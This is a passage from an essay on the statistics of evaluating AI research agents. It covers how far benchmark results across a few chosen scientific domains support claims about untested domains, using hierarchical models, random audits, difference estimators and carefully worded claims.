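| 1.4 | 25% | 4% to 95% |

The middle column shows a useful property of hierarchical models, which pull a domain's estimate towards the overall average. The pull is stronger when the domain has few tasks or when τ is small. If τ is 0, the model attributes the poor biomedical score to chance, while a large τ keeps the estimate close to that score.

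More tasks would help separate real differences between domains from chance, but six domains would still be too few to estimate τ precisely. Even if an evaluator knew all six true rates exactly, the 95% range for τ would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times its estimated value. With 20 domains, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.5 times.

Outside knowledge can fill some of this gap. Little imagines a sample of seven measurements with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a margin of ±0.93 around the average. If the analyst knows from elsewhere that the true standard deviation is 1.5, the right margin is ±1.11, even though it is wider. Bayesian analysts express such knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each value of τ before the test. METR's finding that the same models differ enormously between software and visual computer use is a reason to doubt that τ is close to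 zero for any wide range of domains. The analyst must still judge how far τ is above zero for the domains that matter to a particular claim, and with six domains that judgement will largely determine the answer.

### Why agreement among agents doesn't settle it

*NatureBench* analyses ten agents and finds that broadly the same domains are hard for all of them. When the six domains are ranked by difficulty for each agent, the rankings correlate with the consensus ranking at between 0.71 and 1.00. The paper concludes that the domains "form a stable difficulty gradient".

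But all ten agents attempted the same tasks. Biomedical modelling could be no harder than protein biology in general, while the 14 biomedical tasks in the suite happen to come from papers with unusually strong results. Every agent would then do badly on those tasks, and the rankings would agree just as well as if the whole field were hard. The ten agents produce 140 results on these tasks, but the results still cover only 14 tasks from the domain. The agreement is evidence about benchmark accuracy, because it shows that these tasks are hard for current agents, but it doesn't show whether the next 14 biomedical tasks would also be hard.

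Relational reasoning is the clearest case. It ranks as the easiest domain, but it has only five tasks. Ten of the twelve agents that *NatureBench* scores have a match rate of exactly 60% in this domain, so each solved three tasks, probably the same three. Replacing a single task could move the domain from first place to below protein biology.

The ranking of domains also depends on the criterion. Under a stricter criterion, beating the published result by more than 10%, no agent succeeded on any relational reasoning task, so the easiest domain becomes the hardest. For Claude Opus 4.7, physical modelling moves from fourth place to first, with a success rate of 31%. A hierarchical model fitted to one criterion therefore may not predict domain effects on another. Unsafe actions would be a third criterion, with its own domain effects.

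The same caution applies to a finding that looks relevant to new fields. *NatureBench* reports that agents matched the published result on 28% of the 15 tasks that combine several disciplines, compared with 33% of the other 75, and that eight of the ten agents did worse on the combined tasks. It suggests that integrating knowledge across fields is a distinct difficulty for agents. That may be true, but with only 15 combined tasks, the choice of tasks could easily produce a five-point gap.

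An analyst can represent this by adding a third level to the model that gives each task its own effect, shared by all agents. The task effects then account for most of the agreement, and the uncertainty about domains reappears.

### What finite tests can certify

A hierarchical model links domains by assuming that their effects come from a common distribution. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask what an evaluator can guarantee without assuming anything about the results. The goal is to estimate a model's error rate in each of m environments so that, with high probability, every estimate is within ε of the true rate. An environment is a probability distribution over test questions, so a research domain could be one.

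If no structure links the environments, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m/ε², which is about the number needed to test each environment separately. The proof uses a bad case in which each environment contains a single question that appears in no other. The model's error rate on that question is slightly above or slightly below one half, chosen independently at random for each environment, so results from one environment give no information about the rest. An evaluator who only wants to know the error rate in the worst environment needs just as many tests, because any of them might be the worst.

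The environments in this construction are exchangeable, and their error rates are independent draws from one distribution. An analyst who assumed the right distribution could predict that an untested environment's error rate would be one of two values. But even a correct model of domains can't certify an untested domain, because no amount of testing elsewhere would reveal which value it has.

The cost can fall dramatically when environments share questions. The evaluator can draw questions from one common pool q, and estimate the error rate in environment p by weighting each result by p/q, the ratio of the question's probability in the environment to its probability in the pool. This is much like the Horvitz-Thompson correction for unequal chances of selection. It works badly if some ratios are very large, since a few answers then dominate the estimate. The chi-squared divergence measures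 this:

χ²(p‖q) = the average of (p/q − 1)² over questions drawn from q.

The evaluator chooses the pool that makes the largest divergence among the m environments as small as possible. Wu and colleagues call that smallest possible value the chi-squared radius, V, and show that a number of tests proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

is enough, where δ is the permitted chance of error. Suppose there are 250 environments and δ is 5%. If each environment uses half the questions in a common pool, with equal probability, every ratio is 0 or 2 and V is at most 1. The factor multiplying 1/ε² is then about 17. If no two environments share a question, V is 249, and the formula offers no saving over testing each environment separately. (These figures leave out constants, so they show how the cost grows and aren't budgets.) For a natural class of methods, Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence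 on V is unavoidable.

In this theory, two environments overlap when the very same questions occur in both. Many research domains need regressions, literature searches and data cleaning, but a regression on fish stocks isn't the same question as a regression on tumour sizes. An evaluator could test these shared tasks once for all such domains only by assuming that the agent treats them alike in each domain.

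Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator fully knows the family of environments, and they leave partly specified families for later work. To calculate p/q for virology, the evaluator would need to know how likely each possible task is in virology. Nobody knows this for any research field, let alone for one that doesn't exist yet.

All this concerns average error rates. A guarantee that an agent never fails, or fails on only a few inputs, is much harder to get. For example, a program might accept about a billion inputs (2³⁰) and fail on a block of 1,001 consecutive ones at an unknown position. An evaluator who runs 100,000 tests would have at least a 91% chance of seeing no failures. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for logic circuits of limited size and expect a similar result for neural networks.

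Knowing how a system works can greatly increase what a few tests reveal about it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program known to compute a parity function, which reports whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. If it computes the wrong parity function, it is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a handful of random tests will almost certainly expose the error. Nothing comparable is known about research agents. Their failures might be spread evenly or concentrated in an area that no test has covered. Wu and colleagues conclude that anyone who issues a guarantee should state which assumptions about the task family it depends on.

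### Two identical intervals

Suppose two evaluators each have results from 20 of the 250 domains on a list. The first drew the domains at random. The second took them from a convenient suite and assumed that the failure rates in all 250 domains are independent draws from one normal distribution. Both found an average failure rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The first evaluator's standard error is s × √((1 − f)/n), where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of tested domains and f is their share of the list. This comes to 4.3 points. The second evaluator can follow Royall and predict the results in the untested domains.

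1. The overall average is f times the tested average plus (1 − f) times the untested average.
2. The evaluator predicts that the untested average will equal the tested one. The error in the overall average is then (1 − f) times the difference between the two.
3. Under the model, that difference has variance s²/n + s²/(N − n), where N is the length of the list.
4. Multiplying by (1 − f)² and simplifying gives s² × (1 − f)/n.

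The square root is again 4.3 points, so both evaluators report a failure rate between 11% and 29%. The two reports are justified differently, but readers who see only the numbers can't tell them apart.

| | Random draw | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What varies by chance | Which domains enter the sample | The failure rates themselves |
| Meaning of "95%" | About 95% of possible draws give an interval that contains the true average | The interval contains the true average 95% of the time if the model is right |
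| Why untested domains are covered | Each had a known chance of selection | The model says their rates come from the same distribution |
| What an outsider can check | The list, the draw and the missing domains | The fit to tested domains, and the argument that untested ones are similar |
| Prediction for one new domain | None | A range, which is wide if τ is large |

Little would object that this comparison is too favorable to the random draw. The multiplier that turns 4.3 points into a margin of 9 comes from the t distribution, which assumes normally distributed results. A design-based interval would use 1.96, which is justified only for large samples, and would be too narrow. So with 20 domains, the first evaluator already relies on a model. Little asked a class of doctoral students to choose between this t interval and a Bayesian interval based on a normal model with a standard prior.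 The two intervals are identical, but two thirds of the students preferred the t interval because it seemed to assume less.

He also argues more broadly that models are hard to avoid and that it is better to state them openly. Little (2003), in *To Model or Not to Model?*, observes that finite population sampling is perhaps the only area of statistics where analysts rely mainly on the randomness of the draw. Even there, he argues in the later paper, the choice of formula implies a model. For instance, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate follows from assuming that results are roughly proportional to inclusion probabilities, and it can perform very badly when they aren't. The argument is decisive for the second evaluator, because nobody drew the sample at random and without a model there is no interval.

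Little agrees with sceptics that every model is wrong, but he rejects their conclusion that inferences from models must be wrong too, because the damage depends on how wrong the model is and on how the sample arose. The sceptics' best evidence is the bias in Hansen's 1983 simulation. Valliant notes that selection there was ignorable and there was no nonresponse, so the bias came from the model alone. Little answers that early critics attacked models that left out features of the sampling design. Analysts should include those features and check that their intervals would contain the truth about 95% of the time in repeated samples from the same design.

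This answer works well for a national survey, where the statisticians know the design because they carried it out, but it helps the second evaluator much less. A filtered suite has no known inclusion probabilities to put into the model and no design from which to draw repeated samples, so the safeguards that make Little's models trustworthy are missing where evaluators of research agents need them most. Little would use a model in both cases, but he would prefer the first evaluator's data. He calls random sampling "enormously valuable" because it limits the need for debatable assumptions about whether a sample is representative.

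Meng's formula quantifies the difference using the correlation between whether a domain is tested and its failure rate. In a random draw, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.06, which moves the first evaluator's average by 4.3 points. This equals the standard error, so the first evaluator's interval already allows for it. In the second evaluator's suite, the correlation depends on the builders' choices. If it is −0.20, the true average failure rate is about 34%, well outside the interval of 11% to 29%, which doesn't account for those choices.

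## Checking the assumption and wording the claim

An evaluator who chose test domains for convenience has to persuade readers that the untested domains resemble them. Several checks can help. Most reuse results from the tested domains, so they can expose a bad assumption about those domains but provide little evidence about the untested ones.

### Predicting a domain from the rest

The easiest check is to hide one domain's score, predict it from the scores in the other domains, compare the prediction with the real score, and repeat for every domain in the suite.

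The best agent on *NatureBench* matched or beat the published result on 21% of the biomedical modelling tasks. Its scores in the other five domains average 53%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If we treat those five scores as draws from one normal distribution, the 95% range for a sixth is 33% to 72%, so the prediction fails for biomedical modelling. It succeeds for each of the other five domains. Even a correct model would miss at least one of six predictions about a quarter of the time, so this result is only a reason to suspect the model.

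Leaving domains out can also show how much a conclusion depends on any one of them. Hardy and colleagues refitted their model of agent leaderboards nine times, dropping a different benchmark each time. Dropping CORE-Bench Hard increased the uncertainty most, so their rankings depend on that benchmark more than on any other.

But this check only tests whether the chosen domains resemble each other. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in fields with public data and 30% of the time in fields without it. If a suite is built on public data, any nine of its domains will predict the failure rate in the tenth almost perfectly, but the same prediction will be far too low for fields without public data. Leaving out a whole group, such as every domain that needs a laboratory, is a harder test, but it is only possible if the suite includes such domains.

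Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates with results on four benchmarks that they had left out of their model. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ with the outside rankings was 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. This is encouraging, but each comparison included only six to 20 language models, and two of the four outside benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, are closely related to benchmarks in their model. Hardy and colleagues don't treat the result as evidence that the estimates would hold in every real use.

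### Early and late additions

If a suite grew over time, its builders may have started with the easiest fields. An evaluator can run one version of the agent on every domain and compare its failure rates on the early and late additions. A higher rate on the late ones would suggest that fields still outside the suite are even harder, much as the later electricity suppliers in Allcott's study saved less than the first ten. But the rate could also be higher because builders often write harder tasks as agents improve.

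A permutation test shows whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the agent's failure rates in six domains, in the order the builders added them, are 2%, 4%, 5%, 9%, 12% and 15%. The first three average about 4% and the last three 12%. If the domains are exchangeable, all 20 ways to pick which three count as late are equally likely. Only one gives a gap this large in this direction, so the chance of seeing it is 1 in 20, or 5%.

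Five domains can be divided into two early and three late ones in only ten ways. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 10%, so a test at the usual 5% level could never reject exchangeability, however much the agent's performance deteriorated.

MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, a guide from a statistical software library, warns that no single test can detect every violation and that failing to reject exchangeability doesn't prove it holds. It also tells users to keep the data in its original order, because shuffling destroys the patterns the tests are meant to detect. If a suite's builders publish its domains in alphabetical order without dates, nobody else can run this check.

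Larger suites make the tests more sensitive, but data from the suite can only be grounds for rejecting exchangeability between tested and untested domains, never for confirming it. If all 250 domains on a list are exchangeable, then any ten of them are too, so evidence against exchangeability among the ten is also evidence against it for the 250. But the ten can be exchangeable even if the 250 are not. Suppose the ten tested domains give exactly the same results in two cases, but the agent fails 5% of the time in the other 240 domains in one case and 50% of the time in the other. Any test that uses only the ten results must give the same answer in both cases.

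### What the untested domains look like

An evaluator can compare tested and untested domains without running the agent, using only a list of the domains in the target population and some recorded features of each. Here is an invented comparison for a suite that covers 20 of 250 subfields.

| Feature | 20 tested subfields | 230 untested subfields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public data | 95% | 35% |
| A program can grade the work | 90% | 30% |
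| Needs a laboratory | 0% | 43% |

The last row shows that any claim about laboratory work would rest entirely on assumption. The second row reflects a problem described in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever machines can score.

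The table can't show whether these features affect how often the agent fails. The suite can't either, because only one tested subfield lacks public data. Even close agreement in such a table wouldn't establish that the tested subfields can stand in for the untested ones. The Italian census districts matched the country on seven averages and were still unrepresentative in other ways. The comparison is most useful for deciding where to test next.

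### A random audit

An evaluator has to test some of the untested domains to learn about them directly. Drawing the domains for this audit at random prevents anyone from choosing the convenient ones.

1. The evaluator publishes the list of 250 subfields and marks the 20 that the suite covers.
2. The evaluator registers a prediction, such as "the average failure rate across the other 230 is at most 10%", together with the definition of failure and the plan for building tasks.
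3. Someone outside the company that made the agent draws eight of the 230 at random.
4. The evaluator tests the same version of the agent in all eight and publishes every result.

Registration stops the evaluator from redrawing the subfields after an awkward selection or relaxing the definition of failure after a bad result. The developer also shouldn't learn which subfields were drawn until the test is over, because it could then train the agent on them. Evaluators already keep test data secret for similar reasons. A NIST programme that began in July 2026 with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video withholds its datasets from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

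Suppose the suite has 100 tasks in each of its 20 subfields. The agent's failure rates across these subfields range from 1% to 9%, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The audit also uses 100 tasks per subfield. Two possible results follow.

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rates in the eight subfields (%) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 8, 12, 16, 20, 25, 28, 30 |
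| Average | 5% | 18% |
| Standard error | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 95% range for the average of all 230 | 3% to 7% | 10% to 26% |

In the second outcome, the prediction fails narrowly, since the bottom of the range is 10.4%. Comparing the subfields' failure rates gives much stronger evidence that the suite is unrepresentative. Six of the eight audited subfields have higher failure rates than any of the 20 in the suite. If all 28 were exchangeable, the chance that the six worst would all be among the audited eight is about 1 in 13,000. This comparison is also a formal test of exchangeability, but it can detect a difference that tests within the suite can't because it includes results from the untested group.

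The first outcome supports the prediction but doesn't rule out a small group of subfields with very bad results. If 20 of the 230 subfields were like this, eight random draws would miss all of them 48% of the time. An evaluator worried mainly about rare disasters needs a larger audit, or extra draws from the fields where a disaster seems most likely.

The audit relies on a random draw of subfields, so it loses much of its value if nobody can build tasks for some of them. The subfields that are hardest to test are the most likely to drop out, so an audit budget should probably cover a few expensive subfields properly instead of many cheap ones.

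### Correcting the suite

A small random sample can also correct a large convenient one. The simplest way is to let the suite's results count for the suite's own subfields and the audit's results for everything else. In the second outcome, the average across all 250 is

(20 × 5% + 230 × 18%)/250 = 17%,

with a 95% range of 10% to 24%. An evaluator who had treated the original 20 as a random draw would have reported 5%, plus or minus 0.9 points. The corrected margin is about eight times as wide.

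In this calculation, the suite contributes very little, because it covers only 8% of the list. Evaluators can get more out of it by using it to make predictions. They fit a model to the suite's results, perhaps adding experts' forecasts, and predict the failure rate in each of the 230 untested subfields before the draw. The audit then measures how wrong the predictions are, and the estimate for the untested subfields is

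average prediction for all 230 + average of (actual − predicted) in the eight.

Suppose the predictions average 11% across the 230 and 12% in the eight that the audit draws, where the actual average is 18%. The predictions for those eight are 6 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 11% plus 6 points, or 17%. (Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator.) The margin now depends on how much the prediction errors vary rather than how much the failure rates vary. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 9 for the rates, the margin falls from 7.6 points to 3.3.

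The model's predictions don't have to be accurate for this to work. If they are all too low by the same amount, the audit corrects them completely. But if they are useless, their errors vary at least as much as the failure rates, and the evaluator gains nothing over a plain average of the eight failure rates.

The correction isn't always worth making. If failure rates across the list have a standard deviation of 20 points, the simple corrected estimate has a standard error of about 6 points. If the suite's uncorrected estimate happened to be within 4 points of the true rate, it would be closer than the corrected estimate more often than not. But an evaluator can't know that the suite is that close without testing outside it.

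### One sentence at four strengths

Suppose the developer in this example wants to announce that "the agent fails in only 5% of scientific research". The evidence could support four versions of this claim that are more careful, each broader or better justified than the one before.

| What the claim covers | Rewritten sentence | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This suite | "The agent failed 5% of the suite's 2,000 tasks." | Correct grading and a full report of every task |
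| More tasks in the same domains | "It would probably fail 4% to 6% of new tasks that we built in the same way in these 20 subfields." | Tasks that behave like independent draws from everything the builders might have written |
| A named population, under a stated model | "If failure rates in all 250 subfields on our list come from the same normal distribution, the agent fails 4% to 6% of the time on average." | The list, the model, and reasons to think that the untested subfields fit it and that selection is ignorable |
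| A named population, from a random draw | "Across the 250 subfields on our list, the agent probably fails 10% to 24% of the time on average. We tested 20 chosen subfields and eight random ones." | The list, the draw, and results for every subfield drawn |

The first two claims correspond to what NIST AI 800-3 calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The last claim assumes the second outcome of the audit, and its range would be about 3% to 7% under the first outcome.

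The second and third sentences contain the same numbers, but the third covers more than twelve times as many subfields. All the extra risk comes from its "if" clause, which a headline writer would cut. Even after the second outcome, the developer could defend the third sentence as literally true, because it only describes what would follow from a model that turned out to be wrong. Anyone who publishes such a claim should therefore give the reasons for the model next to the number.

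Developers who only want to claim that their agent beats a rival need different evidence. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine of their main benchmarks, so a suite that ranks agents well may still be a poor basis for the 5%.

### The statistical part and the scientific part

The gap between the second claim and the announcement the developer wanted to make is an old problem in statistics. Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, divided most practical inference into two steps. The first, from the data to a population like the one observed, is statistical. The second, from that population to the one of interest, depends on knowledge of the subject. In their example, a geneticist experiments on one race of fruit fly. Statistics can support conclusions about that race, but the geneticist will usually, and often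 wisely, extend them to the whole species or to other insects.

Cornfield and Tukey compared this to crossing a river by two bridge spans that meet at an island. Statistics covers the span from the near bank, and subject knowledge covers the span to the far bank. Investigators can move the island by changing what they observe. Moving it towards the far bank may weaken the statistical span, but Cornfield and Tukey thought this was often worthwhile when the subject-knowledge span was weak.

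For a research agent, the second claim has a margin of one point, but its statistical support covers only the 20 chosen subfields. Extending it to all of science takes a separate argument. The random audit widens the margin to seven points but extends the statistical inference much further, so the remaining argument is only from this list and these tasks to scientists' real work.

The third claim is harder to place because its calculation looks entirely statistical. But it assumes that untested subfields share the tested ones' distribution, and that assumption is about science and agents, so it belongs to the second span. Adding tasks to the suite can't strengthen the assumption, but learning why the agent fails could.

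*Statistical models*, a chapter on analysing collections of texts, recounts how researchers in the psychology of language argued over the same point in the 1970s. Experimenters had been testing people on a handful of words and drawing conclusions about language in general. In 1973 Herbert Clark argued that they should analyse the words as a sample, much as they already did with the people. Edward Wike and James Church replied in 1976 that this couldn't make the words representative, and that generality comes from replication by many researchers. The two sides were closer than they seemed, because Clark's method gives a margin for the population of words that the experimenter's selection procedure would produce, and he accepted that this population is hard to identify.

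Edmund Coleman suggested in 1979 that papers report two analyses, one for the items tested and one for a wider population. *NatureBench* shows what this would look like for agents. The best agent's success rate on new tasks from the same mixture of six domains is 48%, plus or minus 10 points. Its average success rate across a wider population of similar domains is 47%, plus or minus 15 points. Reporting both margins would show readers that the choice of domains adds uncertainty, although the second margin still assumes that the six domains behave like a random draw from the wider population.

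### Putting the limits in the report

The second part of the inference is easier to criticise if authors write it down. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper in psychology include a statement of the population its findings should apply to, with reasons. The statement should cover the participants, materials, procedure and historical period. The paper observes that authors usually describe where their participants came from but not whom they think the participants represent, so readers assume the broadest possible claim.

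One of their examples comes from an experiment on false memories. Researchers suggested to students that they had once put slime in a teacher's desk, and more of the students "remembered" doing so if they had also seen a class photo from the time. According to the sample statement, photos will generally increase false memories of similar events, but the rates may well differ in other studies, and nobody should use them to predict false memories of childhood abuse. Suite builders could make the same distinction between a claim that one agent beats another and a claim that an agent fails 5% of the time.

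For the invented suite, a statement might read: "We expect a failure rate near 5% in other computational subfields with public data, because the agent uses the same methods there. We expect more failures in laboratory work and don't know what to expect with confidential records. The result applies to the September 2026 version of the agent." Simons, Shoda and Lindsay also suggest ending such a statement with a standard sentence saying that its authors have no reason to think other characteristics matter. Suite builders could honestly add that sentence only after listing every filter they used.

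A short follow-up, *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), gives another reason to write such statements in advance. After a replication fails, people can always argue about whether it differed too much from the original. If the agent later fails often in a new computational subfield with public data, the invented statement was wrong, and the people who wrote it can't say that the claim never covered that subfield. Frequent failures in a laboratory subfield, however, would be what the statement predicted.

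Official guidance for AI evaluators is moving in a similar direction. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. The third of its three parts deals with analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), this part asks evaluators to do the following:

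- quantify the uncertainty in their results;
- share details of the evaluation and consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages;
- release transcripts of what the AI system did, which the draft describes as an emerging practice;
- qualify their claims.

Princeton University notes that the draft names two sources of variation that add together. One is the randomness in a model's answers, and the other is the hypothetical sampling of test items. These correspond to runs and tasks, so an evaluator who quantified only those two would leave out the variation between domains. The draft does warn that the analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format and the task environment.

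The international network's guidance, which builds on the draft, says evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start and acknowledge what they leave out. It says a precise definition "bounds the scope of the claims that can be made from the results". But it mostly covers tests of language models without tools, and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft, for the extra problems that agents raise.

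Results for each test item would be especially useful if builders labelled each item with its domain and the date they added it. Outsiders could then leave out one domain at a time, or compare early additions with late ones, without the developer's help. For a random audit, they would also need the list of domains the claim covers and access to the same version of the agent.
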